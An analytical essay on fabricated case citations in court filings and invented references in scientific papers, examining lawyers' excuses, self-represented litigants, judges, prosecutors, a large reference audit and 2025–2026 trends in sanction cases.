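The court had given Millan eight days. At a minute per case, looking up all nineteen would have taken about twenty minutes, and the first few would have exposed the problem. Lack of time better explains why he bought a brief than why he did not check it. He told the court he had not checked it because he had concentrated on the "gist" of the argument and "could not imagine" that a licensed lawyer would make up cases.

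Sandeep Seth, a patent lawyer in Houston who works with one paralegal, used ChatGPT while his mother and aunt were dying. His sworn statement in Lexos Media IP's *Response to Show Cause Order* (2026) includes his prompts. In the second, he told ChatGPT to act as a judge and write an order in his client's favour, because he thought this would produce the best cases. He meant to check the results before filing, but said he didn't, either because he thought he already had or "just because of my scrambled state of mind".

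In *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.* (2026), the judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas listed eleven problems in the brief. Only one cited case, *Hockett v. City of Topeka*, did not exist. Most of the other problems involved real decisions that Seth had misquoted or misdescribed. Opening all eleven authorities would have taken about two hours, and Seth first used ChatGPT at least nine days before the filing on July 7, 2025. The judge was sympathetic but could not understand why Seth had not asked for an extension or for help from the other lawyers on the case.

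Those lawyers are the main difficulty for an explanation based on Seth's grief. Four others signed the brief, and none of them looked up its authorities:

- Christopher Joe, the lead lawyer, never read it.
- Kenneth Kula was on a family holiday abroad and did not read it either.
- Michael Doell, a junior lawyer, added exhibit numbers and fixed small typing errors. Nobody expected him to check the work of a lawyer with thirty years' experience.
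- David Cooper, the local counsel in Kansas, received it on the day it was due. He read it, but no citation looked wrong to him.

Ordinary working conditions still explain part of this. Cooper got the brief too late to check it comfortably, and Doell was too junior to question it. Joe and Kula's firm was working on contingency. But Joe and Kula argued to the court that their firm banned AI and that they had no reason to think Seth was using it, not that they had been too busy.

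### Reasons to plead pressure

Lawyers facing a penalty have good reason to describe themselves as overwhelmed. Nardacci fined Desmarais $1,000, below the usual range of $1,500 to $15,000, and her reasons included his illness and the emergency schedule. Smith (2025), in *NY Judge Declines Monetary Sanctions Over Fake AI Citations*, reports that a magistrate judge imposed no fine on lawyers in a school employment dispute after finding that one lawyer's grief for her husband caused the mistake.

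Lawyers gain less by blaming other people. In the ABA Journal's *'Don't blame your associate' for your AI mistakes or hallucinations* (2026), Texas judge Roy Ferguson says that most judges are more lenient with lawyers who own up, and he warns lawyers not to blame their staff. A well-advised lawyer will therefore apologise, accept responsibility and mention any hardship, whatever caused the error.

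Some of these accounts are false or incomplete. The public radio station WYSU (2026) reports that the lawyer in the Nebraska divorce appeal first told the justices he had mistakenly uploaded a working draft from a computer that then malfunctioned. He later admitted using AI. In *Fivehouse*, the court found that Renfer had shown a "lack of candor". A decision published by the New York courts describes a 94-page filing that Innocent Chinweze submitted on the morning of his hearing, which included "mitigating factors". The judge called it "an extremely odd document". Chinweze is apparently the New York lawyer in 404 Media's collection who blamed vertigo, a persistent illness and malware.

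Seth's account is also incomplete, since he traced eight of the eleven problems to his two ChatGPT prompts but did not explain the other three, which also appeared in a second brief. He had a lot at stake because much of his work comes from other firms, and he told the court that a public record of the mistake would make them less willing to hire him.

Admissions that hurt the person making them deserve more trust. Desmarais's admission that he had known about invented citations supported Nardacci's finding that he had acted in bad faith. Private messages are also better evidence than apologies written for a judge. Cronkite News, an Arizona news service, describes a Denver lawyer who denied using AI and later accepted a 90-day suspension. Investigators found a text in which he told a paralegal that, "like an idiot", he had not checked ChatGPT's work.

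Even if all the lawyers who said they were under pressure were telling the truth, their accounts would not show that pressure raises the risk of filing fabricated citations. If 60% of lawyers are overloaded in a typical month and workload makes no difference, about 60% of the lawyers who file fabricated citations will still be overloaded. To measure the effect of workload, we would also need to know how busy lawyers were when they used AI and filed accurate briefs, and courts don't ask them.

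### Briefs written before ChatGPT

Most of these pressures are much older than language models. Pfefferkorn mentions caseloads, unreliable support staff and personal troubles, and says "that was already true long before AI". Lawyers in 2015 also fell ill before deadlines, worked for flat fees and signed drafts written by other people. If these pressures were enough to put invented cases into briefs, courts should have been finding such cases for decades.

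They found only a few, such as *Gonzalez-Ayala v. United States*, the Puerto Rico case from 2009. Some older fabrications probably went unnoticed, because judges and opponents had less reason to look for them. But when an opponent searches for an invented case, the failure to find it is hard to ignore. The rise since 2023 would be an illusion only if nearly all of the older fabrications went unnoticed.

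Liu and colleagues collected direct evidence of what lawyers used to get wrong. Their checking agent flagged some citations and quotations that they had not altered in federal appeals briefs from 2012 to 2021. Among these they found 17 clear mistakes in 13 briefs:

- Seven were misspelt case names, such as "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe*.
- Five were wrong numbers, such as volume 624 for volume 642.
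- Five were misquotations, such as "jurisdiction over all" for "jurisdiction of all".

All 17 involve real cases. The researchers could not locate three other citations but did not conclude that the cases were invented. One was to 715 F. Supp. 270, dated 2010. The first series of that reporter ended in 1998, so the lawyer probably meant the second series and left out "2d".

These findings don't give an error rate, because the researchers examined only what the agent had flagged. Appeals briefs are also among the most careful documents lawyers file, and a hurried motion in a trial court might be worse. But the mistakes are what one would expect from people copying real sources imperfectly.

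Someone who blames pressure could answer that the pressure has changed. The push to adopt AI is new, and the share of Texas lawyers using it doubled in two years. Some fields have also become busier. Law & Crime's *'Unacceptable': Judge says lawyer could be sanctioned and client could face charges* mentions a surge in emergency immigration petitions like those Desmarais and Millan filed.

Pressure to adopt AI leads to invented cases only because the tools invent them. If a vendor had sold the same lawyers a faster search engine that returned only real decisions, they might have become just as careless without filing a fabricated citation. Heavier caseloads in immigration law can't explain why patent and prison lawyers began citing invented cases in the same years.

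### A habit that used to be harmless

Pressure may still matter a great deal. Overworked lawyers may have been filing unchecked citations for decades without anyone noticing, because the citations were real.

Before language models, a lawyer usually found a case by opening it in a database or a book, which confirmed that it existed. Copying a citation from an old brief, as supervisors at Butler Snow usually did, was nearly as safe, because someone had once opened the case. A lawyer who skipped the check risked citing an outdated case or a wrong page, but rarely an invented decision. That last risk is greater with ChatGPT, because it can supply a citation to a case that nobody has ever opened.

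A constant habit of not checking citations could suddenly become visible, as an example with hypothetical figures shows. Suppose lawyers leave the citations unchecked in 30% of briefs, both before and after ChatGPT. If one older draft in 50,000 contains an invented case, lawyers will file about 6 briefs with invented cases per million. If one AI-assisted draft in 20 contains an invented case, they will file 15,000 per million.

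Suppose overworked lawyers skip the check 60% of the time and others skip it 15% of the time. Overworked lawyers will then file invented cases at four times the rate of the others, both before and after 2022. Pressure would predict which lawyers file invented cases, but the arrival of the model would explain why so many began doing so after 2022.

Some evidence suggests that the habit is old. Millan had been buying briefs through Lawclerk for five to seven years, so he started well before ChatGPT's release. In the Arizona case in which a lawyer redacted her colleagues' names, the district court describes an office that routinely used outside drafters. A managing paralegal assigned each brief to a contract writer, and the lawyer who signed it relied on that writer and an internal review. The judge in the *Lexos* case cites a 1989 Supreme Court decision for the rule that a lawyer who signs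 a filing cannot delegate the duty to check it. Law & Crime reports that a New York judge condemned an immigration lawyer's "cut-and-paste lawyering". Charlotin told Cronkite News that lawyers have always relied on imperfect work by interns, paralegals and juniors, and that the AI cases cast "a spotlight on sloppy, bad lawyers".

Cooper's conduct in *Lexos* suggests that the habit was not simply laziness. In an earlier filing in the same case, he noticed an incomplete citation, found the decision and corrected the reference. He checked what looked wrong, which catches many human mistakes because a misspelt name or a missing number often stands out. It doesn't work on citations invented by a model, which usually have every part in the right place.

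But this evidence doesn't establish how common the habit was, since a lawyer can read a case and still misspell its name. Some of the lawyers said they used to be more careful. Seth said he normally did his own research, and Millan said he would go through a purchased brief if it was for a federal appeals court. If they were telling the truth, ChatGPT did more than expose an old habit. It gave them finished text with citations already in it, which removed the step at which they would have read the cases.

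Older briefs could help show which account is right. If lawyers were already citing cases they had not read, briefs from the 2010s should contain many real cases that do not support the point, including some that later rulings had overturned. If lawyers were reading the cases they cited, such errors should be much less common than in recent briefs prepared with AI. The 17 mistakes don't provide this evidence, because Liu and colleagues did not systematically review the older briefs for misstated holdings.

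## The same failure among people who are not in law firms

People outside law firms filed most of the fabricated citations on record in the United States, which suggests that a firm's billing, staffing or supervision is not needed to produce them. Judges, arbitrators, prosecutors and scientists have also cited sources that do not exist. All these people can use the same language models as lawyers at firms but work under different conditions, so comparing them helps to separate the effect of the tool from that of the workplace.

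### People without lawyers

Self-represented litigants account for 885 of the 1,492 American matters in Vaquill's October 2026 download of Charlotin's list. Someone arguing their own case has no client to bill or partner to satisfy. They usually ask the chatbot for cases, read the reply and sign the filing themselves. A person working alone can't repeat the failure in *Lacey*, where each lawyer left the citations for another to check.

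The comparison is imperfect because most people without lawyers also lack legal training. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) describes an experiment in which lay people and trained lawyers wrote up claims from the same facts for a mock online court. The lay writers were worse at reporting the legally relevant details, and retired judges who did not know who had written each claim rated theirs lower. In another study the paper cites, models given a prompt with necessary facts missing assumed them without saying so and answered anyway 41.1% of the time. So people without legal training are the most likely to write prompts that lead a model into error, and the least able to notice the error.

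Lack of access to paid databases is a weaker explanation, because people without lawyers also file most of the recorded false citations in Canada, where case law is free to search. The price of the AI may matter more. Willison quotes Pfefferkorn as saying that people without lawyers depend on "free or low-cost AI tools", the kind Liu and colleagues tested.

Self-represented litigants seem to file fabricated citations more often than lawyers, though the size of the gap is unclear. According to The Decoder, people suing without a lawyer brought 16.8% of federal civil suits in fiscal year 2025, up from about 11% in the two decades before. If that share held for every court on Charlotin's list, self-represented litigants would appear about seven and a half times as often per suit as lawyers. The true ratio is probably much lower, because about a third of the American entries come from state courts,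 where Lou and Shin report that roughly three-quarters of civil cases involve at least one person without a lawyer. Judges may also read self-represented litigants' filings more suspiciously.

People without lawyers may also use AI more. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI in more than a third of 2026 civil suits in two California counties, excluding debt collection cases. If lawyers draft with AI less often, some of the gap reflects how many people use the tool rather than how carefully they use it.

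Self-represented litigants and lawyers make very similar errors. Of the 50 most recent matters Charlotin listed in late January 2026, 28 involved self-represented litigants, 21 involved lawyers, and one involved a prosecutor.

| | Self-represented litigants (28) | Lawyers (21) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one invented case | 26 (93%) | 20 (95%) |
| A false quotation or misrepresented source | 13 (46%) | 10 (48%) |

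If the errors came mainly from the people, lawyers who misremember the law should have made a different mix of errors from laypeople who have never studied it. However, the numbers are small, and courts notice invented cases more easily than other errors in anyone's filing, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

### Judges and arbitrators

Some judges have relied on invented cases even though they have the legal training and research databases that most self-represented litigants lack. Like those litigants, judges have no clients.

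The Supreme Court of India's *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd*, decided on July 2, 2026, concerned an insolvency order from a company tribunal in Mumbai. The tribunal had relied on six precedents. The Supreme Court found that three did not exist. The other three citations led to real decisions, but those decisions did not contain the paragraphs the tribunal attributed to them, and the tribunal had misnamed one of them. An appeal tribunal listed all six in its own judgment without noticing the errors.

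The bank that had won the order swore that its lawyers never cited these cases and that the tribunal had found them through its own research. The Supreme Court called the material AI-generated and set aside both rulings. But it did not identify a tool or a user, so the use of AI is an inference from the kind of error. The judges said they were not concerned with the cause of hallucinations, which was a matter for "engineers and scientists". Newswav's *Supreme Court asks BCI to form expert panel* describes another case, in which a trial court in Andhra Pradesh relied on four non-existent judgments.

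On April 22, 2026, a Québec judge annulled an award that cited fictitious authorities. The award was made by Michel Jeanniot, an arbitrator, or private decision-maker whom the parties use instead of a court. He had decided a healthcare dispute in favour of a health authority in August 2025, according to Law360's *AI Hallucinations Kill Montreal Arbitrator's Decision* (2026). Mondaq reports that the fictitious authorities were the only cases or commentary offered as legal support for the award, so removing them would have left nothing to uphold. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) states as fact that he used an AI tool, while Practical Law's *Québec Superior Court annuls arbitral award due to fictitious authorities* (2026) describes the cases as "likely generated by AI".

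The evidence is firmer for two American federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, who withdrew error-filled orders in July 2025. Neals later told Senator Charles Grassley that an intern in his office had used ChatGPT, and Wingate told him that a law clerk had used Perplexity. Both said the draft had gone out before the office's usual review. A judge's office can therefore fail much as Butler Snow did, when text from a junior or senior colleague is accepted as ordinary work.

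### Prosecutors

Prosecutors work for a salary, so they have no fee to protect, but many have heavy caseloads.

Deborah Leslie, an assistant district attorney in Georgia, was defending the murder conviction of Hannah Payne, who is serving life in prison plus 13 years. According to the Supreme Court of Georgia's opinion in *Payne v. State* (Land, 2026), Leslie filed a brief opposing a new trial and then prepared most of the trial judge's order denying one. The order contained at least nine citations to cases that did not exist or did not support the point. When asked about them at oral argument in March 2026, Leslie said she did not believe they had been in her version of the order. Nine days later, she swore that she had drafted the briefs and the proposed order with AI and had not verified the citations. She also identified twelve more bad citations.

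Leslie's admission establishes that AI was used. The court suspended her from practising before it for six months and told the trial judge to issue a new order that neither side's lawyers had written. Nothing in the opinion suggests that the trial judge used AI. The judge signed a document from a prosecutor, much as LoDuca signed Schwartz's brief in *Mata*.

In England, Ravinder Dhillon, a senior prosecutor at the Crown Prosecution Service, decided in April 2026 to continue prosecuting a boy who was 11 at the time of the alleged offence. Her written reasons referred three times to *R v J*, a 2024 appeal that does not exist. She later said she had meant *R v JTB*, a real 2009 decision, but the boy's lawyers replied that the principles she cited were not in that case either. The High Court called her explanation "unsatisfactory" and held that the error made no difference to the outcome.

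*CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) notes that the court did not say how the false case got into the record. The evidence that AI was involved comes from the *Guardian*, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026). The newspaper understood that an internet search had produced an AI summary containing the fictional case. The CPS confirmed only that the mistake came from legal research on the internet.

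If the newspaper is right, Dhillon may never have decided to use a chatbot. Search engines now put AI-generated text above the links, so a prosecutor obeying a rule against AI research could still copy from it. The CPS told the *Guardian* that its policy already barred AI from legal decisions and required human checks.

Of these six episodes in India, Québec, the United States and England, only the three American ones include an admission that someone used AI. The other three are weaker evidence about language models, though entirely invented precedents were rare before ChatGPT. All six are good evidence that the failure can happen outside law firms.

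### An audit of 111 million references

The court cases above are known only because somebody noticed the errors. Scientific papers allow a better test, because researchers can check every reference in a large collection, including those nobody has complained about.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers written since 2020. The papers came from PubMed Central, which holds biomedical journal articles, and from three sites where researchers post drafts, arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN. The test was whether a work with the cited title exists, and it had four steps:

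1. Software extracted each title and looked for a close match in two large indexes of academic work, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. This matched 95.1% of references.
2. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, removed entries that were probably not academic works, such as news articles. The unmatched share fell to 2.33%.
3. The researchers extracted the remaining titles again more carefully and repeated the search, which reduced the share to 1.54%.
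4. They looked up what was left on Google Scholar, and accepted a reference if it appeared there or if several papers had cited a work with the same title.

Some real references still fail all four steps because of a garbled title or an obscure source. Zhao and colleagues therefore counted only the increase in unmatched references above the normal error rate as hallucinated. They based that rate on the unmatched share before language models came into wide use, which stayed roughly level through late 2022. With invented numbers, if 1.0% of references were unmatched in 2022 and 1.4% in 2025, they would estimate that 0.4% of references in 2025 were hallucinated. The estimate does not identify which references those are.

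| Collection | Main subjects | Hallucinated share, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Mathematics, physics, computing | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Social sciences, law, humanities | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Medicine and biology | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The estimate for all of 2025 is 146,932 hallucinated references. It includes a projection for the last months of the year, for which the researchers assumed that the trends up to August continued. They consider the total a lower bound, and the fourth step supports this, because it would accept an invented title as real if several papers had copied it from one another.

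Zhao and colleagues also examined 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. By August 2025, hallucinated references were 4.5 times as common in those manuscripts as in the accepted ones, but 78.8% of all hallucinated references had got past the moderators. Someone who studied only the rejected manuscripts would have missed most of the hallucinated references and concluded that the problem was confined to unusually bad papers. People who count false citations from court decisions have a similar problem, because they see only the citations that a court addressed.

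The audit also provides evidence on whether a few careless authors produce most of the invented references, which is the scientific version of the firm-fault hypothesis. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references were unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. Most of the affected papers contain a few false references among many real ones, as one would expect if ordinary authors accept a model's suggestions without opening every source.

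### Fields, teams and experience

Rates were highest in the social sciences and computer science, where other research suggests that authors use language models heavily. Across arXiv's subfields, estimated AI use in writing correlated with the hallucination rate at 0.44. AI use would then account for about a fifth of the variation between subfields (0.44 squared is 0.19). The real connection could be stronger, because the measure of AI use is crude and relies on the wording of abstracts. But fields probably also differ in how carefully people check references.

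Less experienced authors were also more likely to cite works that don't exist. On arXiv, last-named authors whose papers had hallucinated references had published 62% fewer earlier papers than last-named authors on similar papers from the same time and field. The gap was 73% on SSRN and 27% in PubMed Central. Newcomers may use AI more, and they are less likely to notice an unfamiliar title in their own field.

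Single authors and small teams had substantially higher rates than large teams. Lawyers at large firms also appear in court records less often than expected. Differences in who gets caught can't explain the scientific gap, which makes a real difference between small and large law firms more plausible. But a co-author in a laboratory and a partner in a law firm do different jobs, and the *Lexos* brief reached the court with five lawyers' names on it.

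The invented references also show signs of how models write. When a false reference named a real scientist, that person had on average 69% more publications than the scientists named in comparable real references. A model is most likely to produce names that appear often in its training text. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) describes suspected fabrications in which a plausible but non-existent title comes with an identifying number that belongs to an unrelated paper. Similarly, the volume and page given for *Varghese* led to another case.

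### How far to trust the audit

Something other than AI might have caused part of the increase. *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026) lists paper mills, which sell fake research, and deliberate misconduct as other sources of invented references. Both existed before 2022, though, and would need to have grown suddenly in every field to explain the results. Paper mills may also use language models now, in which case the paper mill and AI explanations overlap.

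Topaz and colleagues audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers and found much lower rates than Zhao and colleagues estimate. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that they found a fabricated reference in one of every 2,828 papers in 2023, one of every 458 in 2025, and one of every 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the share of papers with at least one hallucinated reference rose by at least 2 percentage points in every collection, or at least one paper in 50.

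Much of that difference may come from method. According to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), Topaz and colleagues verified only the references that carried a standard identifying number, about 97 million of 126 million, so they would have missed any invented reference without one. They also had to judge each reference individually, whereas Zhao and colleagues needed only to measure how far the error rate had risen above its old level. The true level of invented references is therefore uncertain by a factor of about nine. However, both audits found that invented references used to be much rarer and that the sharpest increase came in mid-2024.

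*Biomedical Reference Generation* cites an estimate that 89% of biomedical papers published at the end of 2025 showed signs of AI-assisted writing. If that is roughly right, a large majority of the authors who used a model did not publish an invented reference, even by the higher estimate of how many papers contain one. Many of them probably asked only for help with their English, and others must have removed false references before anyone else saw them.

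Zhao and colleagues suggest that the problem is probably worse in court filings than in scientific papers, because science has better indexes and more layers of review. I doubt that indexes make the difference. A lawyer can check whether a case exists about as easily as a scientist can check whether a paper does, and opposing counsel has a reason to look. Nobody has audited a random sample of briefs, so we can't yet say which field has the worse problem.

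Business consultants have the problem too. Hale (June 2026) reported in *A major KPMG report on AI* that a publication by KPMG, one of the world's largest accounting and consulting firms, was full of AI hallucinations. KPMG is not short of staff or money, but one example doesn't show how often consultants make this mistake.

### Circumstances that all the groups share

The table applies Mill's Method of Agreement to these groups in a simplified form.

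| Circumstance | Lawyers in firms | Self-represented litigants | Judges and arbitrators | Scientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clients to bill | Yes | No | No | No |
| Legal training | Yes | Rarely | Yes | Rarely |
| Several people working on the text | Often | Rarely | Often | Often |
| Deadlines | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Language models within reach | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sources that nobody opened | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |

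Billing, legal training and teamwork are each missing from at least one group, so none of them is necessary for the failure. That rules out any explanation that depends entirely on how law firms operate, though these factors may still make the failure worse inside firms.

Everyone has deadlines, so the comparison doesn't rule them out as a cause, but they existed long before the rise in invented sources. The remaining explanation is the models, combined with people's readiness to accept a convincing reference without opening it. That readiness is not limited to people who use AI. The appeal tribunal in India repeated six false authorities from another tribunal's order, and the trial judge in Georgia signed the prosecutor's draft. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv drafts into scientific journals and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained after review and editing.

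It is less clear that fluent writing persuades these readers. Editors and judges may be used to references being real, in which case they would have accepted the same ones in a clumsy paragraph. An experiment could test this by giving people the same invented citations in well-written and badly written drafts and recording how often they look them up. If writing quality made no difference, better warnings about AI's confident style would do little good, and only a routine check of every source would help.

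## Whether case counts follow better models or tougher courts

Court decisions about false AI citations multiplied in 2025 and seem to have declined in 2026. Over the same two years, developers released better models, judges imposed heavier penalties and some courts changed their rules, so the timing may help show which of these matters most.

In late December 2025, Charlotin knew of 712 such decisions worldwide, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). He was adding two or three a day in September and five or six a day by December. A separate count of American federal courts shows that the growth continued into the new year. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* found 367 cases in all of 2025 and more than 220 in the first three months of 2026.

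Charlotin's quarterly figures for 2026, which Robert reports, then turn downward.

| 2026 | Cases | Cases per day |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 462 | 5.1 |
| Second quarter | 435 | 4.8 |
| Third quarter | 376 | 4.1 |
| Fourth quarter, to November 23 | 117 | 2.2 |

### How much of the fall is delay

Counts for recent quarters are always incomplete because Charlotin finds some decisions months after a court issues them. He seems to assign each case to a quarter by the date of the decision, not the date he added it. Between October 10 and late November he added 150 entries, but he counts only 117 for the whole quarter so far. At least 33 of the additions were therefore decisions from earlier quarters.

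The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, so 944 of his 2,334 cases date from earlier years. He knew of only 712 at the end of 2025, so the count for those years has since grown by about a third. Another 86 cases, an increase of 23%, would bring the third quarter of 2026 level with the first quarter. Later additions could therefore erase much of the decline up to September.

Decisions added late are less likely to erase the drop in the fourth quarter. Around the end of May 2026, when the list had 1,522 entries, Charlotin had already logged 50 decisions dated May 19 to 29, or about 4.5 a day. He now gives a similar rate for the second quarter, 4.8 a day, so he was finding most decisions within days then. If he worked as quickly in the autumn, the fall to 2.2 a day is mostly real.

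But Charlotin may have been adding cases more slowly. He told Bloomberg Government in December 2025 that keeping up the list was "really starting to feel a bit too much", and a slowdown in his work would produce the same curve as better models. A fresh count of the decisions that carry a Lexis or Westlaw warning would help, since the publishers attach those warnings independently of his list.

### What each explanation predicts

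Wider use of AI, the obvious explanation for the rise, may not account for all of it. American entries went from 37 in 2024 to 524 in 2025, while the share of Texas lawyers using AI only doubled in two years, according to Langham (2026), writing for the Maryland State Bar Association.

Courts and opponents also became more alert. Bloomberg Government reports that opposing lawyers learned they could recover the cost of contesting a motion that cites fake cases. They now have a financial reason to look for them. By June 2026, judges were criticising lawyers who failed to report the other side's fakes, according to an ABA Journal story reposted by Currier (2026). Some of the rise also comes from how Charlotin collected decisions, starting in the spring of 2025 and having to find earlier ones afterwards. People may also have begun to check less as they got used to chatbots.

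The total is the product of these factors. If the number of AI-drafted filings, the share of them with an unnoticed false citation, and the share of those that reach the list each grew 2.4-fold, the total would grow about 14-fold, which is roughly the actual increase.

The fall has at least as many possible explanations, and they predict different patterns.

| Explanation | Lawyers and self-represented litigants | Invented cases and misrepresented ones |
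|---|---|---|
| Rise: more use | Whichever group adopts AI faster grows faster | Both grow |
| Rise: more alertness | Both grow, especially against an opponent with a lawyer | Misrepresented cases grow faster, because more people open the sources |
| Rise: less checking | Lawyers grow faster, since few self-represented people ever checked | Both grow |
| Fall: better models and search | Both fall, perhaps lawyers first if they pay for better models | Invented cases fall faster |
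| Fall: citation checkers | Lawyers fall faster if they are the main buyers | Invented cases fall faster |
| Fall: penalties and court rules | Lawyers fall faster, because they can lose their licence | Both fall if lawyers read the cases |
| Fall: delay in logging | Both fall equally | Both fall equally |
| Fall: judges stop writing about it | Self-represented people fall faster, because a judge can easily skip a warning | Minor misquotations fall faster |

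### A steady split between lawyers and everyone else

Langham's yearly totals from July 2026 can be compared with the counts of lawyers' cases that Vaquill took from Charlotin's list in October. Subtracting the earlier years' cases from the October figure gives the total for 2026.

| Year | American entries | Involving lawyers | Lawyers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11 | 4 | 36% |
| 2024 | 37 | 14 | 38% |
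| 2025 | 524 | 207 | 40% |
| 2026, to October | About 920 | 361 | 39% |

From 2024 to 2025, lawyers' cases grew about 15-fold and everyone else's about 14-fold. Such similar growth is hard to explain by causes that apply only to lawyers, such as a decline in professional habits or a push by law firms to adopt AI. Wider use of AI, more alert courts and Charlotin's searching would affect both groups.

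The same comparison can test whether penalties caused the fall. Lawyers were responsible for about 40% of the 462 cases in the first quarter, or about 185. If only lawyers had responded to penalties, and they accounted for the whole decline of 86 cases by the third quarter, their share would have fallen to 26%, or 99 of the remaining 376 cases.

Lawyers' actual share seems to have stayed higher. When UNC Law Library looked at the start of June, lawyers accounted for about 40% of 1,058 American matters. By October they accounted for 587 of 1,492, or 39%. This means lawyers made up about 38% of the matters added over the summer, or between 32% and 44% allowing for the rounded June figure. The test is rough because some of those additions were older decisions, but it counts against the idea that lawyers' fear of penalties explains the decline. Penalties could have contributed if they also frightened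 self-represented people, but those people are less likely to read about other people's fines.

### Whether subtler errors are replacing invented cases

A *Texas Lawyer* headline on November 16, 2026, suggested that subtler errors may be replacing fake citations. The Fifth Circuit had made a similar point in February, writing that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or false statements of law (quoted in Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*).

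This is what better models and search should produce, since retrieval and citation checkers do more to remove invented cases than misquoted ones.

Charlotin's coding of individual decisions gives some evidence. The table compares the 50 matters from late January 2026 discussed earlier with 50 of his entries for November 2025 and 50 for May 2026. It leaves out two May entries that had no coding.

| Decisions dated | Entries | Something invented | Only false quotations or misrepresentation |
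|---|---|---|---|
| November 4 to 17, 2025 | 50 | 39 (78%) | 11 (22%) |
| January 2026 | 50 | 47 (94%) | 3 (6%) |
| May 19 to 29, 2026 | 48 | 42 (88%) | 6 (13%) |

The three batches show no shift towards subtler errors, which were, if anything, more common in November 2025. But the numbers are small, and all three batches predate the steepest part of the decline, so the headline could still be true for the autumn.

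Even if misquotations really are a growing share of errors, that could be because invented cases are becoming rarer while the number of misquotations stays level. Misquotations are also harder to catch, so some of the apparent improvement may come from errors going unnoticed.

### The case for better models

Charlotin attributes most of the decline to improved models and tools, and he discounts older evidence against them. In a May 2026 essay on the legal website LLRX, he praised the Stanford study of commercial research tools but called it "old and outdated", and noted that even when it came out, its authors acknowledged that they had not tested newer models.

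Liu and colleagues seem to disagree with Charlotin, but both can be right. In June 2026, Liu and colleagues wrote that the problem was "not yet self-correcting". They had found no steady improvement across eight default models of free ChatGPT, and GPT-5.1 did worse than the best GPT-4o model. Those models date from late 2023 to late 2025, while the decline Charlotin describes is from 2026.

Their results are more useful for explaining the rise in cases. Free ChatGPT's citations were far more accurate in mid-2024 than in 2023, yet courts saw many more false citations in 2025. So a lower error rate per citation doesn't guarantee fewer bad filings. Liu and colleagues also expect cheaper drafting to increase the number of filings.

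Timing is also a problem for Charlotin's view, because courts rule after briefs are filed, sometimes long after. Sandeep Seth filed his ChatGPT brief in July 2025, and the judge ruled in February 2026. The ruling on Richard Rollo's brief took about ten months. Some of the decisions from the summer of 2026 must therefore concern filings that people wrote the previous winter, soon after GPT-5.1 appeared. The near-zero rates in the Thai test come from models available in November 2026, so they are weak evidence about the models people used for those filings.

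That difficulty is smaller for the fourth quarter, when the drop is largest. Many courts also rule within weeks, so a better chatbot released in the spring could have affected the summer's count. Better models remain the most plausible single reason for a real decline, mainly because they would reduce errors by both lawyers and self-represented people, and the steady split between the two groups suggests that their errors fell together. The obvious test would be to run the newest free models on American drafting prompts like those of Liu and colleagues, but nobody has done this yet.

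### Warnings, fines and suspensions

Official warnings came well before the sharpest rise in cases. In July 2024, the American Bar Association told lawyers to check a model's output before filing it, and there were 14 times as many American cases the following year. In February 2025, a federal court in Indiana wrote that "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct" (quoted in Liu et al.).

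At that time fines were modest. In April 2025, a magistrate judge in New York put the usual range at $1,500 to $5,000. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) reports warnings in about 28% of the 719 cases known in mid-December and fines in about 19%. Most of the 51 American fines were below $5,000.

The largest penalties then grew quickly. *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, in Oregon, has the highest total for a lawyer on Charlotin's list, at $110,204.38 according to Vaquill. In December 2025 the court imposed $15,500, struck the plaintiffs' main briefing and permanently dismissed their claims. The lawyers had deleted the fake cases but left in the statements of law they supposedly supported, which the court called a coverup. In March 2026 the court added the other side's legal fees. UIC Law Library reports that a local lawyer who had not meaningfully participated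 in the case had to pay 15% of the fees, more than $14,000, and the visiting lawyer the rest. The opponents' fees therefore made up about 86% of the total.

Other courts went beyond money:

- In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, the Sixth Circuit fined two lawyers $15,000 each, made them pay more than $30,000 in fees, and sent the matter on for possible discipline.
- In *Rivera v. Triad Properties*, a federal court in northern Alabama suspended a lawyer from practising there for three months and ordered him and his firm to pay more than $47,000.
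- In *Lnu v. Blanche*, in June 2026, the Ninth Circuit suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months and fined them $2,500 each.

Enforcement remained uneven. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a Seventh Circuit case in which the majority only reminded a creditor's lawyer to "exercise care and diligence", while the dissent called for sanctions. The Indiana court had found light sanctions insufficient, but in May 2026 it fined the lawyer in *Davis* $2,000, less than its magistrate judge had recommended.

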